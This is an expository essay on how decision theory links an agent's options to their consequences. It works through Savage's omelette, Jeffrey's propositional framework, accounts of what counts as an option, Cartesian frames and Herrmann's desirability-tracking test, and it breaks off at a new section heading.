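# Control in decision theory: how an agent's possible decisions are linked to the consequences it has preferences about

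## What is a notion of control for in a theory of choice?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when outcomes depend partly on what they do. Almost every theory of choice starts from two lists. One contains consequences, the things an agent cares about, ranked by the agent's preference, which theorists often express in numbers called utilities. The other contains options, the things the agent can decide to do. The two lists rarely overlap. For example, a person may prefer a long life to a short one but can't simply choose a long life. They can choose to take up running, which may or may not lengthen their life. Control, in the sense that decision theory needs, is the relation that links the two lists by assigning to each possible decision the consequences that the agent then evaluates by its preference.

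In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) finds the connection between deliberation and control in Aristotle, who remarked that people do not deliberate about things their own agency cannot bring about. He also cites Ellery Eells, who in 1982 described deliberation as envisaging the possible consequences of various courses of action and then judging their merits. An agent's preferences are enough for judging the consequences, but they don't help it envisage what those consequences would be.

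A preference ranking alone does not determine what an agent should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She most prefers to stay dry with nothing to carry, and she would rather carry an umbrella and stay dry than get wet. To conclude that she should take the umbrella, she also needs to know that umbrellas keep rain off and that leaving one at home does not prevent rain. A second walker with the same ranking but an umbrella full of holes should leave the umbrella behind.

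### Savage's omelette

The standard example comes from Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is still the source of economists' core theory of decision. Richard Jeffrey retells it in *Savage's Omelet* (online 2022). Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it now or waste it. You can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away unopened.

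The egg has two possible conditions and the agent has three options, which gives six consequences. Savage described these consequences in words; the utilities in brackets are only an illustration.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into the saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
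| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Only using the bowl can lead to the cook's favourite consequence, the six-egg omelette with no extra washing-up, but it can also lead to the worst consequence in the table. So he can't just aim for the best consequence and has to weigh what each option may lead to. For this he needs probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly he believes the egg to be good or rotten. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible consequences, each weighted by the probability of the condition that leads to it.

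Suppose the cook gives a good egg a probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for a rotten one.

- Bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0
- Saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6
- Throw away: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2

The saucer is the best choice. If the eggs come from a better shop and the probability of a good one is 0.95, the figures become 9.5 for the bowl, 8.9 for the saucer and 7.05 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the bowl. The bowl is better than the saucer when the probability of a good egg is above 0.875. Throwing the egg away is best only when that probability is below one third.

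The cook's ranking of breakfasts stayed the same, and only his beliefs about the egg changed. The advice can also change while both his ranking and his beliefs stay the same, if the link between decisions and consequences changes. If the cook could lift a rotten egg out of the bowl with a spoon, it would not spoil the others. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl would then lead to a five-egg omelette and a spoon to wash, worth about 7 on this scale. With the probability of a good egg still at 0.8, the expected utility of using the bowl would rise from 8.0 to 9.4, which is higher than that of using the saucer.

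Some of the link is in the columns too, where it is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines states, the conditions at the head of the columns, as things outside the decision-maker's control. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, build their whole approach on a similar idea, which they call unresponsiveness: an uncertain quantity is unresponsive to a set of decisions if our choice makes no difference to its value. The condition of the egg is unresponsive in this sense, since eggs do not go bad from being put in saucers. That is why the calculation could use the same 0.8 in every row. Had the cook labelled his columns "I get an omelette" and "I get no omelette", he could not have done so, because the chance of an omelette differs from one option to the next. So anyone who draws up such a table has already decided what the agent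 controls and what it does not. (Whether states must be causally independent of the options, or only independent as evidence, is a long quarrel.)

### Acts as functions

Savage turned the table into a general theory. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) lists its four parts: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. On this view, breaking the egg into the bowl is the function "six-egg omelette if the egg is good, no omelette if it is rotten". Savage therefore makes control part of the definition of an act, and the theory needs no separate account of which consequence follows from a decision in a given state.

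The omelette calculation starts from probabilities and utilities, but Savage wanted to recover them from the agent's preferences. For example, if the cook would rather receive a prize only if the egg is good than receive the same prize only if it is rotten, he thinks the egg is more likely to be good. If an agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, enough comparisons of this sort determine a single probability measure over states and a utility scale over consequences (fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit). The agent then prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem.

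The method needs a great many comparisons, so Savage required the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, which later writers call the rectangular field assumption. Herrmann notes that ten states and ten consequences already make ten billion acts. Even the omelette example, with two states and six consequences, has 36 acts, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys all the eggs if it is good. Another produces a perfect six-egg omelette whatever the condition of the egg. This act has an expected utility of 10 whatever the probability that the egg is good, so it is at the top of the cook's ranking even though he cannot perform it.

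The cook therefore has the same problem with a ranking of all 36 functions as he had with a ranking of breakfasts. He can't use it to decide what to do until somebody marks the three functions that correspond to things he can do, and Savage's theory has no part that does this.

Jeffrey objected to the other 33. In *The Logic of Decision* he considered an act that makes a coin toss decide next week's events, with heads bringing thermonuclear war and tails bringing fine weather. He was writing about an earlier theory by Frank Ramsey, but, as Herrmann points out, Savage's theory also requires such acts. Nobody believes that a coin could decide such a thing. To take the offer seriously, the agent would have to entertain alarming ideas about the person making it and revise her views on what causes wars and weather. Those views are among the probabilities that the method is supposed to measure,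 so the measurement itself would change them.

A defender of Savage can reply that people compare imaginary prospects all the time without believing in them, and that a cook with three options never has to rank the war coin. This reply has some force where advice is concerned, because the omelette calculation still works given probabilities and utilities from some source. It has much less force for the theorem, because Savage needed the full set of functions from states to consequences to derive the probabilities from preferences. The war coin also shows, as the omelette example does not, that the control Savage's acts represent includes links between states and consequences that the agent thinks the world does not contain.

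### Acts as propositions

Jeffrey's own theory, with mathematics by Ethan Bolker, drops the separate categories. "I break the egg into the bowl", "the egg is good" and "there is a six-egg omelette" are all propositions. The agent has one probability measure over the whole collection of propositions and one measure of desirability. The collection must be closed under the logical operations, so if it contains two propositions, it also contains their negations, their conjunction and their disjunction. It need not contain a proposition for every imaginable causal link.

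The theory's formula for the utility of a proposition A, as Herrmann sets it out, is U(A) = v(A)/P(A), where P is the probability measure and v is a second measure that may take negative values. The division turns a total into an average. Say the cook thinks it as likely as not that he will use the bowl, and gives a good egg 0.8 either way. "Bowl and good egg" then has probability 0.4 and "bowl and rotten egg" has 0.1. The total v for the bowl is 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 4, and 4 divided by 0.5 is 8, the figure from before. For any set of mutually exclusive states S₁, S₂ and so on that covers all the possibilities, the same quantity can take the form

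U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + U(A and S₂) × P(S₂ given A) + …

Savage puts the link between a decision and its consequences in the act, while Jeffrey puts it in the conditional probabilities, which are the agent's degrees of belief in various things on the supposition that she does A. For the omelette, the two approaches usually agree, but they can give different utilities. Suppose the cook knows that he tends to throw eggs away when they smell slightly off, before he has consciously noticed the smell. Then "I throw it away" is evidence for him that the egg is rotten. If he puts the probability of a rotten egg at 0.6 given that he throws it away, the utility of throwing it away is 7.6, compared with 7.2 on the plain calculation. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether a choice should take account of such evidence. Jeffrey's framework does not settle the question,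 and James Joyce has formulated a causal rule within it.

The change of framework also affects which preferences count as coherent. Herrmann extends Jeffrey's war example with a prize of a billion Canadian dollars, which his agent prefers to fine weather. In Savage's theory the agent must then prefer "war if heads, a billion if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails", provided tails is possible. The corresponding preference between Jeffrey's disjunctions can go the other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of war next week is one in a thousand, that of fine weather is one half, and that of the billion is one in a million. Someone who learns only that there will be either war or fine weather can relax, because the chance of war is about 0.2 per cent. Someone who learns only that there will be either war or a billion dollars should be terrified, because the chance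 of war is 99.9 per cent. A sensible person therefore prefers the first piece of news, even though she prefers the money to the weather. The theories differ here because the odds in Savage's gambles are stipulated by the coin, whereas the odds in Jeffrey's disjunctions depend on how likely the agent actually thinks each outcome is.

In Jeffrey's theory the agent has fewer objects to compare, so her preferences reveal less about her and in general no longer determine a unique probability measure. Herrmann mentions two ways to restore uniqueness. One is to assume that utility has no upper or lower bound. The other is to start from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, as well as her preferences. Neither seems outrageous, but each is an extra assumption that Savage doesn't need, because his agent has preferences over the full field of functions.

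### Richness and austerity

Herrmann draws two general conditions from this comparison. Richness requires that a model of an agent represent all of her reasoning about the world, including her reasoning about herself, and that she treat propositions about herself like any others. Austerity requires that the model contain only what she regards as a live possibility. He intends both conditions for an agent who sees herself as part of nature, and both are relative to her beliefs. Her model can include angels if she thinks they may exist, but it can't include a coin that starts a war if she is certain that coins do not start wars.

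Savage's theory fails the standards of both austerity and richness. It fails austerity because its field is rectangular. It fails richness because the agent assigns probabilities to states but not to her own acts, so the theory cannot represent the cook's suspicion that he will throw the egg away. Not everyone considers this a defect. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have both argued that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for her own acts. But even if they are right, the theory still fails richness because it leaves out the reasoning by which the agent comes to believe that some acts are available and others are not.

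Jeffrey's theory satisfies austerity and allows beliefs about one's own acts, but it accounts for the availability of acts no better than Savage's does. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases, but nothing in the formal theory identifies such propositions. "I break the egg into the bowl" and "the egg is good" are both propositions with a probability and a desirability. The cook may well find the second more desirable than its negation, but he can't affect whether it is true, and only the theorist's stipulation keeps it off his list of options.

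On Herrmann's reading of the history of decision theory, theorists have derived more and more from the agent's own attitudes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences but took the probabilities as given. Savage derived the probabilities as well. Jeffrey limited the objects of preference to those that the agent's own logic supplies, which left control as the part the modeller still has to specify.

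### Five requirements

Vladimir Nesov, who has written on decision theory at the online forum LessWrong, said in a discussion under a post of 6 July 2010 that the role of a notion of control is "to present consequences of your possible decisions for evaluation by preference". On this definition, any relation that does this counts as control. Nesov was answering the objection that one can only control real things, such as a lamp, and never an abstract function. He defined control by its use and left open what sort of thing an agent might control.

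Nesov did not say what filling the role involves. The five requirements below are inferred from his sentence and from the gaps in the two theories above, and no author in this literature presents them as a list.

1. *It must settle which decisions are possible.* The cook has three, and the magic omelette is not among them. Savage and Jeffrey both take this information from outside. What makes something an option is a matter of dispute in its own right.

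2. *It must assign a consequence to each possible decision.* Under uncertainty this will be a spread of consequences with probabilities attached. There can be no blanks, because a blank leaves the agent with nothing to compare. An account that covered only the option the agent is going to take would be useless to her, even if it were perfectly accurate.

3. *It must be right at least about the decision actually taken.* If the egg is good and the cook breaks it into the bowl, then a six-egg omelette had better be what the account assigns to that option for a good egg. This is the one place where the world can check the account directly.

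4. *It must describe consequences in the terms that preference ranks.* A complete chemical description of the bowl would be correct and no help to someone who ranks breakfasts. The description must also go far enough. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, teaching notes from a Munich summer school, adds a pizzeria to the story, which may or may not be open. The cook's two acts in that version (same bowl or new bowl) become four, since he can now plan to order or not to order. If the pizzeria is open and he has planned to order, a rotten egg in the bowl ends in a pizza, with a utility of 2, where the simpler story ended in no meal. For a cook who cares about having dinner, a table that stopped at the ruined eggs stopped too early. And if an agent's preference ranks abstract objects, the account has to reach those as well.

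5. *It must be usable before the decision.* "The consequence of using the bowl is whatever in fact follows" is true and gives the cook nothing to work with. He cannot see through the shell, and so he works with probabilities. Nor can the account require him to know in advance which option he will choose, since he is consulting it in order to choose.

These requirements rule out a good deal, but they hardly constrain which consequence is linked to each option. Suppose the sixth egg is good, but a gloomy cook is convinced that breaking it into the bowl will ruin everything, and that if he reaches for the saucer he will knock over the bowl, with the same result. He expects that throwing the egg away will waste one good egg and leave him a five-egg omelette, with utility 7. He throws it away and gets what he expected. He met the requirements, since before acting he had listed his options and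 assigned each a consequence in terms of breakfast. He was also right about the act he took. Yet he chose the worst of his three options, because with a good egg the saucer was worth 9 and the bowl 10.

We can build such an assignment for any option, not just throwing the egg away, by giving that option the consequence that would really follow and every other option something worse. An agent who believes the assignment will choose the favoured option and find the assignment confirmed. When the egg is good, there is one such assignment each for the bowl, the saucer and throwing the egg away. All three meet the five requirements, but they lead to incompatible choices. Such an assignment is a peculiar kind of wishful thinking, because it lets an agent think well of whatever it does.

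The mistakes that survive in this way are all underestimates. A cook who overrated the bowl would use it and learn from the result that he was wrong, but one who underrates it never gets that evidence because he leaves it alone.

If the gloomy cook tries the saucer tomorrow, he will discover that he is not as clumsy as he thought. This works well for eggs, and it is presumably how most people learn what their actions lead to. But to apply the result to today's decision, he must already assume that today's saucer would have behaved like tomorrow's, which is a belief about an option he did not take. Some decisions also come only once, so there is no later trial to learn from.

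A sixth requirement could be that the account is also right about the options not taken. Everyone wants this, but it raises the question of what makes a prediction about those options right. If the egg went into the bin, there is no omelette from the saucer to compare with the prediction. Something else has to make the prediction true or false, perhaps what the decision would have caused, what it would have been evidence for, or what follows from it by logic.

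## What counts as something the agent can decide?

Jeffrey defines an act as a proposition the agent can make true if he pleases. This definition relies on the notion of control it would need to explain, since anyone who can make a proposition true at will already controls it. That is harmless when a theorist specifies the options in advance, but a person who is choosing what to do has to identify her options first. As Herrmann notes, Jeffrey himself wrote in 1977 that deliberation includes identifying one's options as well as clarifying one's preferences.

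### What the agent can do, and how to describe it

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) defines the sense of "can" that matters for choice. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. A hiker at a fork can turn left or right in this sense, because which way she goes depends on her beliefs and desires. Someone who falls out of a helicopter can't avoid hitting the ground, because she will hit it whatever she believes or wants. The definition requires a decision because some things depend on an agent's state of mind without being up to her. In a different state of mind, the hiker might believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't make herself believe it by deciding to.

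This gives a list of the things she can in fact do. To calculate expected utilities she also needs a description of each, and two true descriptions of the same act can have different expected utilities. Suppose you come across a shrub and consider eating one of its berries. It is a blueberry, but for all you know it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. To use invented figures, suppose you give a blueberry a probability of 0.8, and that eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry −50 and walking on 0. "I eat a berry from this shrub" then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−50) = −6, so you should walk on. "I eat a blueberry" is also a true description of what you would be doing, but its expected utility is 5, because it rules out the poison. If it were on your list of options, then by decision theory you should eat the berry.

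The description of an option must not contain anything the agent is unsure of. It must also be detailed enough to distinguish the act from every other act she could perform. "I eat something" is too vague for a hiker who could eat either a berry or a cracker from her bag. Finally, each option must be something that one of the agent's available decisions would bring about. If the options included lifting off into the sky, and that had the highest expected utility, the theory would imply that the hiker is irrational for staying on the ground.

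Each of these demands is reasonable, but it is hard to meet them all at once. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture and the direction of his rifle to the wind, the distance and the quality of the weapon, so he is in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. We need thousands of descriptions to tell these acts apart, and the marksman should be able to become certain, just by deciding, that the description of his chosen act is true. "I aim at the target" fits all of these acts. An exact list of joint torques would fit only one, but he has no idea what his torques are.

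Certainty is a problem even for simple acts. You probably give a tiny probability to your arms having just become paralysed. "I raise my arms" is incompatible with that, so if it counted as an option, anyone who dreaded paralysis would have a reason to keep raising their arms.

### Are options decisions?

The arm example suggests treating an agent's options as decisions rather than bodily movements. "I decide to raise my arms" is compatible with paralysis, so it gives the anxious person no false reassurance. Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that an agent's options are decisions, and Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, defends a version of this view in which the options are exactly the decisions the agent is certain she can make.

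An agent may be certain of something false, so she may be unable to do what the theory recommends. Mullen therefore changes the recommendation. An agent ought to do as much of the best option as she can, and if she can't do any of it, there is nothing she ought to do. He accepts that his account has several drawbacks. People ordinarily call actions rational or irrational, but on his account this depends on the evaluation of decisions. Rationality also becomes less demanding than one might expect. And he loses one argument against an agent whose series of choices leads predictably to ruin, because on his account she could not have decided for or against the whole series.

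Schwarz objects that decisions have the same problem of description as acts. A marksman's decision to shoot at the target fits thousands of different ways of shooting. If he instead decides on a particular set of torques, he doesn't know what he has decided. Suppose someone offers him a prize for deciding on exactly the torques that he could choose. If that decision were among his options under that description, it would be irrational for him not to win the prize, and it plainly isn't.

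Whether an agent can make a decision also depends on things outside the agent. A demon might watch your brain and strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left. Your ability to make that decision would then depend on the demon, and you may know nothing about him. Hedden suggested that the ability to decide is internal, so you can decide on something as long as you don't believe that you would fail to carry it out. But according to Schwarz, Hedden conceded that the demon's victim lacks this ability, and held that decision theory does not apply to such cases.

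Mullen does try to apply it to the case of Brenda, who wonders whether to ford a creek and suspects that a demon might strike her down just before she decides to. "Brenda decides to ford the creek" is a bad description of her option, because if she has decided, the demon has not struck, and the calculation leaves out the danger she is worried about. Mullen replaces it with a conditional: if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it. This can be true whether or not the demon strikes, so the calculation can include the danger. But the conditional is a strange option, because Mullen himself describes it as not action-like, and the account began from the idea that options are things people do.

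### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz's own proposal comes from the way engineers model robots. A robot that wants to move left sends a command to its motors. If the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way, it may stay where it is, so "I move left" has the same defect as "I eat a blueberry". The robot's probability function could instead include a bare label for each command. Let X* be the label for X, the command that usually moves the robot left. X* has no descriptive content, so it does not mean "I move left" or "I send such-and-such an electrical signal". The robot learns from experience that, given X*, it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, and it can revise these figures when the floor gets wet.

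Schwarz thinks we should model all rational choice this way. A human decision is an internal control state with its own label. When deliberation selects a label, the agent becomes certain of it and the corresponding state occurs. The marksman can have thousands of labels without knowing anything about torques. His certainty about the label he selects is harmless, because the label rules out no possibility in the outside world, not even the possibility that he is paralysed. Schwarz calls these options virtual. He does not want meaningless symbols in decision tables, since "I eat a berry" is nearly always close enough.

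This solves the problem of description neatly, but Schwarz admits that the demon is still a problem. He is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who can bring about every control state for which they have a label. In a footnote he adds the greater worry that he might also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they can't. Intuitively, the suspicion that a demon will strike you down for deciding to turn left is a reason against that decision. But if you do decide to turn left, the demon has not struck, so on that assumption the probability of being struck is zero and the danger doesn't affect the decision's expected utility.

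A more basic objection is that the modeller also has to supply the list of available control states and a reliable mechanism that produces each state when the agent selects its label. Schwarz has explained how an agent should represent what it can decide, which was his question, but like Jeffrey, he takes it as given that the agent can decide those things.

### Guaranteeing and excluding

One can also take the options for granted and define what an agent with those options controls, as *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) does. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options, a set E of environments, and a function that maps each option a and environment e to a world, written a · e. Let S be any set of worlds, such as all those in which the agent stays dry.

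- The agent can ensure S if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- The agent can prevent S if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- The agent controls S if it can both ensure S and prevent S.

The walker with the umbrella is a simple case. She can take it or leave it at home, and the environment determines whether it rains.

| | Rain | No rain |
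|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | carrying it, dry | carrying it, dry |
| Leave it at home | empty-handed, wet | empty-handed, dry |

She controls whether she carries the umbrella, because one row ensures it and the other prevents it. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain, since both rows contain a rainy world and a rainless one. She can ensure that she stays dry by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent it, because even without the umbrella she stays dry if it doesn't rain. By this definition, she does not control whether she stays dry.

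If the walker could also jump into a river, she would control whether she gets wet. But this added control would be of no use to her, because she would never want to jump, and her decision about the umbrella would be exactly as easy or hard as before.

Savage's cook is in a similar position. He controls whether he gets a five-egg omelette, since throwing the egg away guarantees one and breaking it into the bowl rules one out, and he controls whether there is a saucer to wash. He most wants the six-egg omelette, but he can only prevent that outcome, not ensure it, so he doesn't control whether he gets it. He still has a decision to make, and he can use expected utility to make it.

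A choice therefore doesn't require control in this sense, only options that differ in what they might lead to or in how likely they make it. The definition of control ignores likelihood because it requires success in every environment, so an umbrella that blows inside out on one walk in ten thousand does not ensure that its owner stays dry. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates the definition for worlds with many agents and adds a weaker notion called manageability. A property is manageable if an agent can ensure it on condition that the other agents behave in particular ways, with some stated degree of certainty.

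The definition is useful for comparing agents whose options we already know, but it doesn't determine what those options are. If we add a row to the walker's table in which she stops the rain, and another in which she starts it, then by the definition she controls the weather.

### Probabilities that follow desirability

In his dissertation, Herrmann, who co-wrote *Cartesian Frames*, instead starts with an agent who has beliefs and desires about all sorts of propositions, none of them marked as an option. He then looks for a pattern in those attitudes that shows which propositions she takes to be up to her.

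Suppose you hear that friends are planning a picnic for Sunday. Fine weather that day is now more desirable to you, but you don't think it's any more likely. Going to the park is also more desirable, and you do think that's more likely. Herrmann's slogan is that an agent takes herself to control a partition if its probabilities track its desirability, where a partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true, such as "I go" and "I don't go". This pattern is a feature of the agent's uncertainty as a whole, because in any single possible world you either go to the park or don't, and nothing in that world shows that the other alternative was open. Herrmann compares this with Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance, in which a belief in chances is just a certain symmetry in a person's degrees of belief.

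The exact condition, which he calls Strong Desirability Tracking, covers an agent with complete control. It distinguishes a piece of evidence E from the event L(E) that the agent learns E and nothing more. A partition with members A₁, A₂ and so on is strongly desirability tracking if for each member Aₙ there is a possible learning event L(Eₙ) such that

1. U(Aₙ given Eₙ) > U(Aₘ given Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ, and
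2. P(Aₙ given L(Eₙ)) = 1.

In addition, for every learning event L(E), any member that meets condition 1 must also meet condition 2. P is the agent's probability measure, and U(A given E) is the average utility of the cases in which A and E are both true. Eₙ may be the trivial proposition, which Herrmann writes ⊤. It is true in every case, so learning it is learning nothing. The requirements mean that each alternative could turn out to be the best given something the agent may learn, and that whenever one does, she is certain to make it true.

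Herrmann's example comes from Keats. Hyperion, the titan of the sun, is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. He would beat Apollo alone but lose if Apollo's sister Artemis joined in. He can ask the prophetess Phoebe whether Artemis will join, and Phoebe never lies but may ignore him. Herrmann gives no figures for this version, so let fighting Apollo alone be worth 10, fighting both of them −20 and abstaining 0. Artemis joins with a probability of 0.3 and Phoebe answers with a probability of 0.5, independently. If Phoebe is silent, Hyperion has only his own estimate, which makes fighting worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. This is slightly better than abstaining, so he fights. There are four cases, depending on whether Artemis joins and whether Phoebe answers.

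| Artemis | Phoebe | Probability | Hyperion | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays away | answers | 0.35 | fights | 10 |
| stays away | is silent | 0.35 | fights | 10 |
| joins | answers | 0.15 | abstains | 0 |
| joins | is silent | 0.15 | fights | −20 |

Before he asks, Hyperion gives a probability of 0.85 to fighting and 0.15 to abstaining. For abstaining, the evidence that meets the conditions is "Artemis joins". Given this, abstaining is worth 0 and fighting −20, and if he learns it he is certain to abstain. For fighting, the evidence can't be "Artemis stays away", because in no row of the table does Hyperion abstain while Artemis stays away, so abstaining has no average utility to compare with the 10 for fighting. This is why Herrmann allows ⊤, which amounts to learning nothing. Over all four cases, the average utility of fighting is (0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × (−20)) / 0.85, or about 4.7,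 against 0 for abstaining, and if Hyperion learns nothing he is certain to fight. No learning event breaks the additional clause, so the partition passes.

The 4.7 is higher than Hyperion's own estimate when Phoebe is silent, which was 1. He does not fight when he knows that Artemis is coming, so his fighting is evidence that she isn't. The difference doesn't matter here because both figures are positive. But suppose the probability that Artemis joins is 0.4. With Phoebe silent, fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so he doesn't fight. He now fights only when Phoebe has told him that Apollo is alone, and the average utility of fighting over all cases is 10. So ⊤ meets condition 1 for fighting, but when he learns nothing he is certain not to fight. Hyperion therefore fails the test, although he decides whether to fight just as freely as before.

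Hyperion also fails the definition if Phoebe is certain to answer. He then never fights both gods and never abstains from fighting Apollo alone, so each comparison in condition 1 is missing one of the two cases it compares. Herrmann treats failure as showing that the agent does not take herself to control the partition, so these two examples count against the definition as written, though less against the idea behind it. Herrmann leaves open whether the definition should use causal desirabilities, which would measure what fighting would bring about. With that change, the utility of fighting for a Hyperion who has learned nothing would be −2, and the definition would give the right answer in the version with 0.4.

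### Partial control

Few agents can make a proposition true at will. Jeffrey's theory allows for this, since an agent who tries to do something raises its probability without raising it to 1, and Herrmann gives a correspondingly weaker condition. In a partition with two members, condition 2 now requires only that the better alternative be more likely when the agent learns the evidence than when the evidence is merely true, that is, that P(Aₙ given L(Eₙ)) be greater than P(Aₙ given Eₙ).

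Suppose Hyperion can't fully govern his temper. He fights with probability 0.2 if Phoebe tells him that Artemis will join, 0.9 if she tells him that Apollo is alone, and 0.8 if she is silent. Artemis again joins with probability 0.3. When Artemis joins, Hyperion abstains with probability 0.8 if he has been told, compared with an average of 0.5 across the cases where he has and hasn't been told. When Artemis stays away, he fights with probability 0.9 if he has been told, compared with an average of 0.85. Being told makes the right response more likely in both situations, so he has some control. He has more control over holding back than over attacking, since he would probably attack anyway.

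With three or more alternatives, the agent could make the best one more likely and still worsen her prospects by also shifting probability from a mediocre alternative to a terrible one. Herrmann therefore also requires that none of the other alternatives become more likely. A further refinement requires that learning the evidence not change the value of any alternative. This limits the condition to cases where the agent improves her prospects only by shifting probability among the alternatives, and not because, for example, she can use the same information again next week.

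### A helpful father

Passing the strong test may not be enough for control. Suppose that Hyperion is strapped into a chariot that only his father Coelus can steer. Coelus overhears whatever Phoebe tells Hyperion and wants the best for his son, so he drives into battle if fighting looks better on the information they share, and away from it if abstaining looks better. Hyperion knows all this. With the original figures, his table has the same four rows as before, with the same probabilities and utilities, so he passes the strong test even though he controls nothing.

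Herrmann leaves open whether desirability tracking is sufficient for control or only necessary, and he considers two ways to strengthen it. One draws on Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that what we are now deciding is, for us, irrelevant to the past. This proposal would also require an agent to treat her acts as giving no evidence about anything earlier. Herrmann thinks this is far too restrictive. It also would not help with Coelus, because it only adds a condition on Hyperion's probabilities, which are the same whether he or his father is driving.

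The other proposal replaces the conditional probabilities in the test with causal ones, so that learning must cause the change and not just accompany it. This separates the two cases, since Coelus reacts to Phoebe's voice and would steer the same way if his son Hyperion had not been listening. If Coelus reads Hyperion's mind instead, what Hyperion learns does cause the chariot to turn, so Hyperion passes even the causal test. But it is then less obvious that Hyperion lacks control, because a father who reliably turns his son's beliefs and desires into movement does much the same job as the son's nerves and muscles. Tracking alone therefore seems insufficient for control, which also seems to require a causal route through the agent's own deliberation.

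### Can an agent predict its own decision?

All of this assumes that Hyperion can have a probability for his own decision while he is still making it, which Spohn and Levi deny. Spohn thought that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can bring about at will, and Levi argued that one cannot predict what one will do while deliberating about it. Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended such probabilities. Herrmann reviews the dispute at length.

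Many theorists measure a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she will bet, and Spohn pointed out that this breaks down for her own acts. Suppose staying at home is worth 5 dollars more to you than going out, and somebody offers you a bet that you will go out. You could pay 1 dollar and get back 7 if you do, or pay 100 and get back 106. The odds correspond to probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.94, but either bet gains you 6 dollars, which is more than the 5 you lose by going out, so you will accept either one and go out. No particular odds, then, express how likely you think you are to go out.

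Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that the problem lies in using a bet to measure the probability. The offer of the bet gives you a new reason to go out, and so changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz adds that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out probabilities for what you will do next year, which most of Spohn's allies want to keep.

Spohn's second argument is that probabilities for acts serve no purpose. An agent compares how good her options are and takes the best, however likely she was to take it. This is true in Savage's theory. In Jeffrey's theory, the formula for an act's utility includes the act's probability, but Herrmann admits that this role is small, since the utility is normally the same whatever the probability is. His better answer is that these probabilities show which propositions are acts. Joyce gives a related answer. For him, an agent regards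 an act as hers to choose if she believes that deciding to do it would cause it to happen, and he argues that she can't have the beliefs this requires without also having probabilities for the act.

Levi's argument from vacuity is harder to answer. Suppose an agent knows her own preferences and beliefs, is certain that she will choose rationally, and has finished weighing her options. She must then give a probability of zero to every option not among the best. But an option she is certain she won't take is no longer a possibility for her. Only the best options remain, so the rule "choose the best" excludes nothing, and she can't use it to criticise her own choices. Frederic Schick showed in 1979 that the agent only needs to know what rule she chooses by, even if she doesn't believe that she is rational. An agent that could prove from its own code what it was about to do would be in the same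 position.

Joyce and Hájek reject the step from "I am certain I won't" to "I can't". Someone may be sure that she will pick the red wine and still be able to pick the white. Joyce's explanation is that a person controls her evidence about her own acts. If she changed her mind, she would lose her evidence that she will pick red and gain conclusive evidence that she will pick white.

Herrmann takes a middle position. He thinks that Spohn and Levi leave the agent's acts out of her picture of the world, which fails his condition of richness, and that Joyce and Hájek credit her with a power she is certain she will never use, which fails austerity. His solution depends on when the agent has the probability. While Hyperion waits for Phoebe, he really is uncertain whether he will fight, and the 0.85 is an ordinary probability that depends on what he may learn. Once he has learned all he will learn,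 the probability is 1 or 0, and Levi is right that there is nothing left to decide. On this view agents can still deliberate, but there is no final moment at which they could equally well have done something else. Levi distinguished rational agents from rational automata, which can predict their own choices, and Herrmann accepts that his agents may only be automata in Levi's sense.

People who are attached to the final moment will find this hard to accept. It also creates a problem for decision theory, because of the options an agent turns down. In Jeffrey's framework, a proposition with a probability of zero has no utility, so the gloomy cook who has made up his mind to throw the egg away has no utility for using the saucer, correct or incorrect. While he was still undecided he had one, an average over the cases in which he would have used the saucer. But as with Hyperion's 4.7, such an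 average can depend on what the agent would have had to learn to act that way, and can differ from what the act would have achieved on the evidence he has.

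## Must a consequence be caused by the decision?

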